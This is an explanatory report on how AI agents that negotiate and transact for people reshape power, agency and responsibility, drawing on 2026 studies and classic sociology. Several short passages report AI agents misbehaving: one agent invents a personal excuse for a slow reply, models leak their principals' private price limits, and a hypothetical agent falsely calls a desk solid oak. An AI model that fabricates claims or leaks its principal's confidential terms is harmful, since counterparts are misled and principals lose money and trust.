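# How AI agents acting for people change power, agency and responsibility in social life

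## What does it mean for AI agents to deal with one another for people?

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions such as sending messages or making purchases and bookings. People and organisations have begun to use AI agents to order groceries, arrange meetings, answer customers and haggle over prices. Sometimes the other party uses an AI agent too, and the two systems settle a matter that affects the people they act for. Agent-mediated interaction is any dealing in which an AI agent acts for at least one side. People have long acted through lawyers, brokers and secretaries, and a central question about AI agents is how far the ideas developed for these human go-betweens apply to software.

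### AI agents and the people they act for

Most current AI agents are built around the same kind of language model that runs a chatbot. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes how developers give the model a way to plan by breaking a large task into smaller ones, a memory for information the task needs, and access to tools, meaning other software and websites. A chatbot asked about a holiday abroad writes an itinerary, while an AI agent compares destinations against the traveller's budget, picks one, and books the flights and hotel with the traveller's login and card.

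An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The counterpart is the party on the other side, whether a person, a firm or their AI agent. The provider is the company that makes or runs the AI agent, and the platform is the shop, site or network where AI agents deal with people, firms or one another.

A mandate is what the principal has told or allowed the AI agent to do, including any limits. Mandates tend to be short. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine someone who asks an AI agent to plan and book a two-week trip to Bora Bora with some beach time and some "cool experiences". The request leaves the AI agent to decide on the airline, the hotel, the total cost and what counts as cool.

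Delegation means giving an AI agent authority to decide or act in one's place, whereas a person who asks for advice still makes the decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars by itself, though both might use the same model. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested how much the arrangement matters when the model does not change. They had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips whose value to each player was private. In one game an AI adviser proposed trades and the player decided, in another an AI coach criticised trades the player had drafted, and in a third an AI delegate acted in the player's place. Players could always ignore the AI and act for themselves.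 The groups' joint gains rose significantly only when players had the delegate, because players with an adviser or a coach often altered or overrode the better proposals. The game was stylised and the result may not hold in other settings, but it is decent evidence that delegation and advice differ in practice.

Software that polishes a message usually leaves even more to the person. In 2020 Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication*, defined the practice named in their title as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. Spelling correction counts, and so do the ready-made replies that Gmail offers, which the sender can pick, rewrite or ignore. But the definition also takes in an AI that carries on a conversation with hardly any input from the sender, and Hancock and colleagues themselves likened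 the granting of such autonomy to a principal delegating authority. So the line between polishing and delegating is not sharp. A workable test is whether the person settles the content before it goes out. Someone who reads a draft and presses "send" has had help with her writing, and someone whose messages go out unread has delegated. (Someone who presses "send" forty times a day without reading is a hard case.)

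### One side, two sides, chains

An agent-mediated interaction is one-sided if only one party uses an AI agent. Operator, an AI agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, ordered groceries and reserved restaurant tables by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser, much as a human customer would, so the business could operate as before. A firm can also use an AI agent to answer customers who type their own messages.

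In a two-sided interaction, both parties use an AI agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market of this kind that the AI company set up among its own staff. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices and in what bargaining style. Each employee then got an AI agent with a budget of $100. The AI agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging system, and nobody could step in or approve a sale. They struck 186 deals for real goods and real money, worth just over $4,000 in all, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. One AI agent asked $75 for an old folding bike, another offered $55, and they settled on $65. Another deal left an employee with a snowboard identical to one he already had, which shows how much a short interview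 can leave out. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic said it would not recommend running AI agents so freely in the real world.

AI agents can also form chains, in which one passes work to another. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an AI agent may delegate to another AI agent or to a human, and may take work from either. They worry that in long chains each member carries out whatever looks acceptable, so small misreadings pass down the chain unchallenged. Suppose a man tells his AI agent that he would like his piano gone by the weekend. The agent passes the listing to a second AI agent with a note that the piano must sell by Saturday. The second hands the buyers' messages to a third and tells it to take the best offer it has on Friday night. Each step is a tolerable reading of the one before,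 but the man may end up selling his piano at a price he would have refused.

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as a transfer of responsibility as well as authority. The narrower definition above leaves out responsibility because, although authority to decide can plainly pass to an AI agent, it is much less clear that responsibility can.

### The sale of a desk

Suppose a woman wants to sell a used desk and would take $40 for it. A man wants a desk and would pay up to $70 for this one. Each has an AI agent and briefs it in a few sentences.

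| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The seller tells her AI agent to sell the desk this week for as much as it can get, and for no less than $40. | The seller |
| 2 | The buyer tells his AI agent to find a used desk for a small room, to pay as little as it can, and to stop at $70. | The buyer |
| 3 | The seller's AI agent writes a description and asks $65. | The seller's AI agent |
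| 4 | The buyer's AI agent passes over several other desks, picks this one and offers $42. | The buyer's AI agent |
| 5 | The seller's AI agent comes down to $58 and then $54, while the buyer's goes up to $48 and then $52. | Both AI agents |
| 6 | The seller's AI agent accepts $52 and the two fix a time for collection. | Both AI agents |
| 7 | The buyer collects the desk and pays. | The two people, who carry out what the AI agents agreed |

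The seller won't take less than $40 for the desk, and the buyer won't pay more than $70. Economists call these limits reservation prices. The difference between them, $70 − $40 = $30, is the total gain possible from a sale, called the surplus. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 70 − *p*, so at $52 she gains $12 and he gains $18. Any price between the limits produces the same $30 in total, but each extra dollar in the price moves a dollar of gain from the buyer to the seller. A price of $55 would have split the surplus evenly. If the AI agents had failed to agree, neither person would have gained anything.

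Neither person saw the other's limit or instructions. The seller does not know that the buyer would have paid $65, or even $70. This is also true of most haggling between people, but when agents do the haggling, neither person sees that either. The seller did not choose to open at $65 or to give way at $52, the buyer did not choose this desk over the others, and neither knows what would have happened if one side had held out for another round. They could perhaps read the messages, but only after the deal is made, and only if the platform or the provider keeps them and lets them look.

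The limits are also the part of a mandate that an AI agent most needs to keep to itself. Had the buyer's AI agent let slip the figure of $70, the seller's could have held out for something close to it. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that a leading AI model may disclose its principal's private information unprompted and give ground at the first resistance, since developers train such models to be open and agreeable. The folding bike in Anthropic's market offers a mild example. The buyer's AI agent announced to everyone, before any seller had replied, that it had up to $100 to spend. (All the participants had the same budget, so the secret was not worth much.)

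If the seller had told her AI agent to check with her before accepting any offer, she would have delegated the bargaining but kept the decision to sell. That would be intermediate autonomy on the six-level scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose, where the AI system does most of the work but needs its principal for the critical decisions. As the example stands, both AI agents are closer to high autonomy, where the system performs every task by itself in certain circumstances.

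### The word "agent"

The English judge Lord Herschell remarked in 1897 that "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'" (quoted by Kolt). The word is still misused. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces its meaning through several fields. In chemistry, an agent is a substance that can take part in a reaction; in economics, anyone who makes decisions in an economy; and in social science, a person or group able to bring about change. Computer scientists adopted the word but never agreed on a meaning, as they acknowledged in their own textbooks in the 1990s.

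The conflict that matters most here is between the meanings of "agent" in computing and in law. In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for a principal and under the principal's control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out seven influential definitions from computer science, and none of them mentions a person for whom the agent acts. These definitions require that a system pursue goals or act on its surroundings, and one describes a system pursuing "its own agenda". Desai and Riedl hold that both fields basically mean an actor for someone else, but that seems not to fit the computing definitions. Economists use the word in a further sense when they study principals and agents. For instance, they count company directors as agents of the shareholders, though this is not a true agency relationship under American law.

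Four specialists could watch the desk change hands and disagree about how many agents took part. A programmer would count the two pieces of software, and a sociologist would probably count the two people. An economist could count both the people and the software, making four. A lawyer might well count none, because the people are acting for themselves and the software, as Desai and Riedl argue, cannot give the consent that a legal agency relationship needs.

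In this report, "AI agent", always written in full, means the software. "Agency" means a capacity, explained below, and calling something an AI agent does not imply that it has this capacity. "The law of agency" means the legal field. Bent similarly uses "agenticness" for the technical property, to keep it separate from the older idea of agency.

### Power, agency and responsibility

Power is the ability to get one's way in a social relation, or to shape what others can get or want. In the desk sale, the buyer came away with $18 and the seller with $12. They never spoke, so he did not get the better deal by out-arguing her. Perhaps his AI agent ran on a better model; in Anthropic's market, people with the weaker of two models got worse prices and mostly did not notice. The platform may also have shown her listing to few other buyers, or a provider may have built her AI agent to close deals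 quickly. Depending on the explanation, the power lay with the buyer or with companies that do not appear in the table.

Agency is the capacity to act for one's own reasons and to affect what happens. The seller had reasons for selling and for setting a limit of $40, but she had no reason for the final price of $52, which she learned only after the deal was done. This raises the question of whether selling the desk at that price was her action at all. Philosophers call it proxy agency when one party's action counts as another's, as when a lawyer signs for a client. Whether software can act as a proxy in this way is an open question. Another question is how the arrangement affected her own capacity to act, since she sold the desk with almost no effort but took no part in the bargaining.

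Responsibility means being the one who can rightly be blamed, praised or asked to answer for something. Legal responsibility for a loss is called liability. AI agents sometimes make things up. In Anthropic's market, one excused a slow reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place. Suppose the seller's AI agent had said the desk was solid oak, though the seller never mentioned oak, and the buyer's agent had raised its offer because of this. The desk turns out to be veneer. The buyer has paid too much and has a fair complaint, but the seller told no lie, the provider knew nothing of the desk, and the AI agent may not be the kind of thing that anyone can sensibly blame. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap if someone ought to answer for the harm but no one meets the usual conditions for blame.

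## Is social life moving toward dealings among AI agents?

AI agents already do a lot of work inside some firms, and in 2026 they load billions of web pages. There is much less evidence that they settle matters with one another on people's behalf, as in the sale of the desk. Sociologists faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they asked how far organisations had taken over dealings that once took place between people. This section starts with their way of sorting dealings because it separates changes that are easy to confuse.

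### Persons and organisations

A company, a trade union or a government can own property, make contracts and go to court. The American sociologist James Coleman called such organisations corporate actors and human beings natural persons. He distinguished dealings between two persons, between a person and an organisation, and between two organisations. A loan from a neighbour is a dealing between two persons, while a mortgage is a dealing between a person and a bank. If the bank sells the mortgage to an investment fund, two organisations are trading that person's debt.

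In *The Asymmetric Society*, Coleman (1982) argued that dealings with and among organisations had grown over the previous hundred years and that this had shifted power away from persons. A bank hardly notices the loss of one borrower, but the borrower may have nowhere else to go, and the bank drafts the contract. Coleman thought corporate actors had also given people freedoms their ancestors never had. He ended the book by asking whether the corporate actor is the last social invention of its kind. He returned to the subject in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), with one chapter on natural persons and the new corporate actors and another on what corporate actors are responsible for.

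AI agents don't add a new kind of party to Coleman's sorting, because an AI agent owns nothing and acts for a person or an organisation that was already there. Any of his dealings can have an AI agent on one side, both sides or neither. AI agents may still shift the balance between persons and organisations, because even a dealing between two persons, such as the desk sale, runs through one or two providers when an AI agent is used.

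### Indirect relationships

Another American sociologist, Craig Calhoun, distinguished direct relationships from indirect ones. In a direct relationship, people are aware of each other as individuals and usually meet face to face. An indirect relationship runs through a large market, an administrative organisation or information technology. Calhoun argued in *The Infrastructure of Modernity* that almost all premodern social life rested on direct relationships, and that the modern age stands out for the growing number, scale and importance of indirect ones.

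He divided indirect relationships by whether the parties know about them. A customer who writes to a large bank about an error on her statement never meets the clerk, but each knows that the other exists. Calhoun called this a tertiary relationship. In a quaternary relationship at least one party is unaware of it, as when a firm analyses card payments for a purpose that the cardholders never heard about. The desk sale involves both. The buyer and the seller each know that there is someone at the other end. But the buyer's AI agent also passed over several other desks, and the people selling those will never learn that it looked at them or why it moved on. (Human shoppers don't explain themselves either, but they look at far fewer desks.)

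Calhoun thought that direct ties had become compartmentalised. They "organize less and less of public life", meaning the institutions that control material resources and exercise power. He did not think they had disappeared or come to mean less to people. Family, friends and neighbours still made up private life, and business still depended on personal acquaintance, such as contacts between banking houses. If AI agents continue this pattern, friendship and family life may look much the same, and the change will be in whether personal contact still settles things like prices, jobs and access to services.

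Calhoun also doubted that computers had begun a new age, and thought they mostly extended a trend that was already two centuries old. He described a computer at a car plant in Wayne, Michigan, that told each worker or robot which parts to add to a chassis and ordered more parts as needed. Software was therefore already placing orders for firms forty years ago, so counting automated orders would not by itself reveal anything new. An AI agent with a short mandate also chooses the product, the counterpart and the terms, and this practice would have to spread for social life to move toward dealings among AI agents.

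### What a shift would look like in data

We could answer most of this question by measuring the share of dealings with an AI agent on one side, the share with one on both sides, and how often a person approves the result before it takes effect. The approval rate shows how often people delegate the decision as well as the bargaining.

The share of dealings in which one side uses an AI agent and the share in which both do need not rise together. Suppose that a fraction *p* of people use an agent for some kind of dealing, and that people meet at random. Then the share of dealings in which both sides use an agent is *p*², the share in which exactly one side does is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the share in which neither does is (1 − *p*)².

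| People who use an AI agent | Dealings with none | One-sided dealings | Two-sided dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 30% | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |

If people deal with each other at random, dealings with an AI agent on both sides stay rare until agents are common, and then increase quickly. Dealings with an agent on only one side peak when half of people use one, and decline after that. So even a very low share of two-sided dealings in 2026 would be weak evidence about the share in 2030. Random meeting is a crude assumption. Markets built for AI agents, such as the one Anthropic ran for its staff, raise the two-sided share by bringing agents together, while shops that turn agents away keep it down.

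### Hours of work at one AI company

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's study of its own workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 AI agents were working about six hours for every hour worked by employees. In the company's research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Both ratios cover AI agents that employees direct. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, notes that the six-to-one figure excludes AI agents that run entirely by themselves, while the finding that AI agents first overtook employees in March 2026 includes them. The two figures therefore aren't directly comparable, and growth since March was probably steeper than they suggest.

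In some fields, people's AI agents write more in a week than a person could read in that time. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read one week's output from their own agents at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, and 43 in finance and accounting, which is more than a normal working week. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, and a week has only 168. An engineer who spent 40 hours just reading would get through less than a tenth of the output.

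Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that about 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude was spent waiting for a person to respond. The AI agents were also bad at signalling what was urgent. One engineer, quoted by Hochstein, compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as insistently as if they had cut a finger. Employees responded by managing the AI agents instead of reading their work, and the share of sessions devoted to managing them rose from 10% to 22%. Some staff set up an AI agent to sort other agents' requests, or had one check another's output.

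This is strong evidence about the approval rate. When AI agents produce this much, a person can approve a sample, a summary or a final result, but not each step. The lack of step-by-step approval may matter less than it sounds if the unread work is good. The Korean summary reports that engineers at Anthropic deleted or reversed code written by AI agents no more often than code written by people. That is a fairly weak test of quality, though, because it misses mistakes that nobody noticed.

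The study is much weaker evidence about dealings between parties. Most of the hours probably went into software, and an AI agent that tests code isn't dealing with another party. Where one AI agent checks another at Anthropic, both work for the same company, so the exchange isn't two-sided in the sense used here.

Direct ties also seem to be changing. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the increase came from the company's growth and from hiring in non-technical roles, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes a rise of 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody. People seem to have met more to decide what to do while AI agents did more of the work, which is roughly the compartmentalising that Calhoun described. At the same time, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Handing tasks to AI agents instead of junior colleagues leaves fewer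 of the direct relationships through which people learn a trade.

Anthropic is a very unusual firm. It makes the AI agents its staff use, and one employee described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything". In an August 2025 survey, its employees said they already used Claude in 60% of their work, a level few other companies had reached. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers interviews at 58 other companies that use Claude. They reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, and many said that AI was most valuable where they had reorganised roles around it. These findings point in the same direction, but all the companies were Anthropic's customers, and interviews cannot show how many hours AI agents worked.

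In programming, the change reaches well beyond one firm. Anthropic, which sells one of the leading agents, reports that the share of projects with AI agent activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, more than doubled after late 2025. As at Anthropic, most of this activity is work that people give to agents, and few of the projects would involve an agent bargaining with anyone.

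### Firms and their suppliers

Purchasing departments offer a clearer case of real dealings. A large company may have thousands of small suppliers and too few staff to negotiate with each, so many contracts renew on the old terms. An AI agent can negotiate them all at little extra cost. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting contracts are binding. PYMNTS is a trade publication with an enthusiastic tone, and "at scale" is imprecise, but binding contracts are better evidence than a pilot project or a statement of intent.

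Whether these contracts count as dealings among AI agents depends on who replies for the supplier. If a sales manager types the replies, only the organisation with more resources has an AI agent. The same article mentions more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, but those took place in a research competition and shouldn't be counted together with Walmart's contracts.

In Coleman's terms, dealings between organisations are a natural place for two-sided interaction between AI agents to begin. Both parties can afford the software, trade with each other repeatedly, and already exchange orders and invoices by computer. This is a forecast based on those circumstances. Testing it would require figures on the share of suppliers with their own AI agents and the share of contracts that a manager reads before signing.

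### Shoppers

AI agents for consumers reached a wide public in the autumn of 2026. In September, Meta released Muse, which can book flights, reserve restaurant tables and buy things. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) describes users giving Muse their card numbers and home addresses so that it can do these tasks. Users fully delegate a purchase to Muse at least when it goes through without a further check.

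Most of the published figures on such AI agents come from companies that sell websites protection against bots. These companies see a lot of traffic, but only on their customers' sites, and they have a commercial interest in making that traffic look like a growing problem. One of them, DataDome, recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, a rise of 41.5%, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, adds that Muse had begun to reach sensitive online forms.

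*AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports October figures from another such company, HUMAN Security. Muse made 59% of the requests from AI agents, and Meta and OpenAI together made 89%. These shares are volatile. Slightly earlier figures from HUMAN Security, which Mousicos cites, put Muse at 72% of daily requests. Still, it seems safe to say that a product barely a month old had become the largest source of this traffic, and that very few providers accounted for most of it.

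About 85% of the AI agent requests that one security firm saw in October went to product and search pages, which Southern (2026) contrasts with checkout in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. This share doesn't show that AI agents rarely buy. An AI agent that loads 17 product and search pages, then three more to fill the basket, pay and confirm, has made a purchase even though 85% of its requests went to product and search pages. Another might send a thousand requests and buy nothing. Request counts are therefore good evidence that people have begun to delegate browsing, but very weak evidence of how many purchases AI agents make.

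Arkose Labs, which also sells protection against online fraud, has figures on activity closer to purchases. Between July and September 2026, more than 65% of its customers encountered AI agents on logins, registrations or checkouts, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*. This is a share of firms, not transactions, so a bank that met one AI agent could count as much as one that met a million. Arkose Labs also found that 97.7% of legitimate AI agent sessions disclosed no verified identity. A shop may therefore be unable to tell whether it is dealing with a person or an AI agent, which makes it hard to measure even the share of dealings that have an AI agent on one side.

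Surveys suggest that users of AI agents are still a small minority. *Yesterday's MarTech, AI & CX News* (2026), a marketing newsletter from The Agile Brand Guide, reports that the firm Channel V Media put the share of American adults who use AI agents at 7.7%. The source is thin, but the figure allows a rough upper estimate of the share of purchases with AI agents on both sides. If all of these people used an agent for every purchase, half of all shops responded with agents, and buyers and shops were matched at random, the share would be 0.077 × 0.5, or just under 4%. The true share in late 2026 is probably well below that, since these people surely don't use an agent for every purchase.

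Not everyone who shops with AI lets it decide. *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reported in July that most users still checked recommendations before buying, especially for costly or health-related purchases. Muse came out two months later and may have changed some of these habits, but probably not most of them by the end of the year.

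### Evidence of advice and evidence of delegation

Much of the evidence people cite for a shift concerns something weaker than delegation. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) reviewed research on people who turn to AI about health, law, money and personal troubles. They found that most studies looked at intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and few observed what people did with the AI's answer when something important depended on it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think delegation is plausible and increasingly important, but say there is too little evidence to determine how widespread it is.

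They define delegation differently from the way it is defined above. In their sense, a person delegates by adopting an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or little thought. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether to sign a lease, reads "yes" and signs a minute later has delegated in their sense, but has only taken advice in the sense used here. Under either definition, a record that she consulted the chatbot or clicked "approve" does not show whether she made up her own mind. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that supervision can become a rubber stamp when people have too little time or information to contest what the machine proposes. The reading times at Anthropic show how easily that could happen.

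*Coding agents in the social sciences* (Anthropic, 2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted AI agents that write and run analysis code by themselves. Part of this gap comes from the questions, because trying something once is a lower bar than adopting it. Even so, the 81% figure is far too high to use as a measure of delegation.

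Surveys of readiness give less direct evidence. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) uses consumer data to predict who will first let an AI agent shop, pay and book for them, and finds that pressure and experience with AI are the best guides. This may help a company choose its first customers, but people often don't do what they say in surveys they would do, and research on automation shows no consistent direction for the error. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies in which people relied on machines too much or too little, or abandoned them after seeing a mistake.

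Their review appeared in June 2026, before Muse, and the autumn's traffic figures are a partial answer to it. An AI agent that opens a product page is doing something for a person, and this can be detected without a questionnaire. The figures still don't link the visit to a decision, because they don't show whether the AI agent completed the purchase or whether its principal looked first. Shops, card companies and providers are well placed to count both.

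### Where the shift is under way

On this evidence, people are handing over work to AI agents quickly in software development and in at least one AI company, where people can no longer read the output closely. One-sided dealings are growing too. Large firms use AI agents to bargain with suppliers, and shoppers have begun to send them to browse and sometimes to buy. Two-sided dealings between separate parties are still mostly a forecast. The forecast is reasonable if adoption continues, because as more parties use AI agents, more dealings will have one on each side. Two-sided dealings would then become common soon after one-sided dealings became ordinary. There is hardly any evidence of AI agents on both sides of private dealings, such as those among friends and relatives, and Calhoun's account gives some reason to expect that people will keep handling many of these themselves.

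Shops could slow the shift by refusing AI agents from outside. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes retailers as split over how far to admit them, and Amazon has blocked them. A shop that cannot tell a customer's AI agent from a fraudster's has a reason to refuse both. Shoppers' caution about expensive purchases could also slow the shift, though that caution would probably fade after a few years of grocery orders without problems.

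Limited human attention could either slow or speed the move toward dealings among AI agents. If people insist on checking each deal their agents make, the number of deals can't grow much faster than the time they have to read them. If they stop checking, that limit disappears, and AI agents will settle many more matters that nobody has looked at. Anthropic's employees, who have the most AI agents to supervise, have mostly moved toward checking less of the output themselves and building tools to monitor the rest.

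## Do two AI agents dealing with each other perform social action?

Sociologists use the German sociologist Max Weber's term "social action" for conduct that takes other people into account, and many explain markets, families and governments as made up of it. If two AI agents perform social action when they haggle over a desk, sociologists can study them much as they study people. If they don't, the only social action in a growing share of buying and selling is what people do at the beginning and end.

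### Weber's definition

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber counts human behaviour as action to the extent that the person "attaches a subjective meaning to it", which is roughly what she thinks she is doing and why. Action is social if, because of that meaning, it "takes account of the behaviour of others" and this steers its course. The others may be strangers, and their behaviour may be past, present or expected in the future. In Weber's example, someone who accepts money in payment acts socially because she expects many people she has never met to accept it from her later.

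Weber used everyday examples to show what counts as social action. An accidental collision between two cyclists is like a natural event, but their attempts to avoid each other are social action, and so is the argument that follows. People who all put up umbrellas when a shower starts are not performing social action, because each is responding to the rain. Someone who learns a useful technique by watching another person is a less clear case. Weber held that the other person influences the learner causally but not meaningfully, because the learner attends to the technique and not to the person.

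In the desk sale, the AI agents seem to meet the part of the definition that an observer can check, because each offer responds to the one before. The people with umbrellas don't respond to each other in this way. But people dispute whether an offer of $54 means anything to the software that makes it, and reading the messages can't settle this, because they would be the same either way.

Weber's text can support either answer. He wrote that action exists only as the behaviour of individual human beings, which excludes software by definition. Yet he also thought that people mostly act out of impulse or habit, only half aware of what they mean, and that no sharp line divides meaningful action from reaction. So even if AI agents lack a clear awareness of what they are doing, that alone doesn't rule out social action. He even allowed for a sociology of people's relations with animals, so far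 as the two understand each other. But he complained that nobody had a reliable way to find out an animal's state of mind, and researchers have much the same problem with AI agents.

### Only the principals act

The simplest answer, and the closest to Weber, is that only the principals act. He thought that we can make sense of a machine only through the meaning that its production and use have for people. The seller acted socially when she set her limit with some unknown buyer in mind, and the buyer did so when he set his. Everything between those decisions and the collection of the desk was a long causal chain. Weber treated companies and states in a similar way: for a sociologist, he argued, no collective personality acts, only the people who make it up. This answer needs no theory of machine minds. (It may be slightly too narrow even for Weber. If a machine's production matters as well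 as its use, the developers who trained the AI agent to be agreeable also belong in the story.)

The view that only the principals act can't fully explain the price. For Weber, explaining an action means finding its motive, and nobody had a motive for $52 in particular, since both people's instructions fit any price from $40 to $70. Weber would have attributed the rest to conditions and stimuli, which he thought could matter as much as action. He listed rainfall and the production rate of machines as statistics of processes without meaning, and crime rates and prices as statistics of meaningful conduct. When AI agents do the haggling, prices become a little more like the first kind, and part of their explanation must come from people who study the software. That doesn't refute the view, but it makes the view less useful as delegation spreads. It also leaves open whether the sale at $52 was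 the seller's own act, which depends on philosophers' accounts of acting through another.

### Agency as something people grant

Other sociologists focus on how people treat a thing, not on what goes on inside it. *The Matrix of AI Agency* (Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski, 2024) calls agency a social status, "a socially granted license to issue actions", which people grant and monitor in their everyday practices. It depends on the abilities that others attribute to a thing and on the thing's relative power in social networks. In Anthropic's staff market, for example, employees went along with what their AI agents settled, so when an AI agent accepted an offer, there was a deal. The same message from the same software would not make a deal in a shop that turns AI agents away.

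Researchers can therefore study the question by watching people, but people don't agree. In Anicker and Flaßhoff's experiment with ChatGPT, some participants treated the chatbot as an agent and others did not. If agency is only a status, it is hard to say that either group was wrong. It is also unclear how this view applies to an exchange that nobody watches. Each AI agent in the desk sale responds to the other as a party that can make offers, but this may not count as granting a licence, since Anicker and colleagues hold that not everything can grant one.

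Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, build on this work and tie agency to accountability. They borrow two dimensions of agency from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and foresee how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, recognise a right to it, or hold someone to a duty. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an artificial agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included some flexibility, but only one included any accountability, which was an expectation that favours will be returned. They conclude that agency belongs to relations among people and things rather than to any single party.

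They suggest asking people who use AI agents whether they would blame an agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They think these questions still sound absurd, partly because blame has no effect on a model that doesn't go on learning. That reason is weaker for AI agents that keep a memory between tasks. In the desk sale, the seller's AI agent had plenty of flexibility, but if the "solid oak" turns out to be veneer, the buyer will surely complain to the seller or the platform.

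Timaite and Castelle also warn of "agency washing", in which companies would escape liability because the law treated their AI agents as persons. The worry is reasonable, but it exposes a gap in their account. If agency depends on whom people hold responsible, a company that persuaded everyone to blame its software would have made it an agent. To call this a trick, Timaite and Castelle need a view about who should answer for the harm, which they can't get just by observing whom people blame.

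### Door closers and messages

The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought other sociologists counted too few things as actors. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, retells his example of the automatic door closer. In the late nineteenth century, owners of public buildings began to replace the porters who shut the door behind visitors with a mechanical device, which cost less but required visitors to time their entrance. For Latour, "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference" is an actor. Both AI agents in the desk sale qualify, since the outcome would have changed without them. So does whatever search ranking put this desk in front of the buyer's AI agent.

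A hinge also counts as an actor in this broad sense, which Schrape finds only partly helpful. He turns to three levels of agency that the German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer distinguish: bringing about a change, choosing between alternatives, and controlling and explaining what one does in terms of intentions. A door closer only brings about a change, while an AI agent that picks one desk over several others also chooses. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer don't reserve intentions for people, because people's own intentions mostly follow shared scripts that engineers could build into a machine. Schrape is more doubtful, because people also draw on unusual experience from other fields, as when John Boyd Dunlop, a vet who had worked with rubber, developed the air-filled bicycle tyre. But this argument rests on what machines can do so far, so it gets weaker as they improve.

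For the Italian sociologist Elena Esposito, the sender of a communication need not be an actor. She follows Niklas Luhmann, who held that society consists of communications, not of people or their actions. In his theory, a communication combines information, its utterance, and someone's understanding of both. It is complete once the receiver understands, and the sender's thoughts are not part of it. Esposito therefore argues in her 2022 book *Artificial Communication* that an algorithm can be a partner in communication without thinking, if people get information from it that is new to them. On this view, the seller's $54 can be a communication even if the sender had no thoughts.

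But when two AI agents deal with each other, there may be no mind on the receiving side either, and Esposito's argument is mostly about machines that communicate with people. If any fitting reply counts as understanding, the computer at Calhoun's car plant was already communicating in the 1980s, provided that another computer processed its orders for parts. If understanding requires a mind, no communication took place until the buyer read that he had bought a desk for $52.

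### The desk sale under each account

| Account | What counts as the action | Who the actors are |
|---|---|---|
| Only the principals act | Setting the limits, handing over the job, and later paying and collecting | The seller and the buyer |
| Agency as a licence (Anicker and colleagues) | Each offer or acceptance that people treat as valid | The two people, and each AI agent for as long as people let its offers count |
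| Agency as accountability (Timaite and Castelle) | The sale, as something the buyer or seller can ask someone to justify | Each person together with an AI agent and perhaps its provider, but neither AI agent alone |
| Latour | Everything that changed the outcome, including the choice of desk and each concession | The people, the AI agents, the search ranking and much else |
| Esposito, after Luhmann | A series of messages in which each takes up the one before | Whoever the messages are attributed to, with or without a mind |

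Only the view that the principals alone act still uses Weber's test of subjective meaning. The others replace it with something easier to observe, such as recognition, accountability, effects or connected messages. By Weber's definition, two AI agents dealing with each other do not perform social action. To change that answer, we would have to drop his restriction to human beings and also find evidence that the offers mean something to the software. The levels of agency proposed by Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer seem the most useful for explaining why the price was $52, because with them we can attribute choices to the AI agents without deciding whether they have minds. They are much less useful for deciding who should answer for the veneer.

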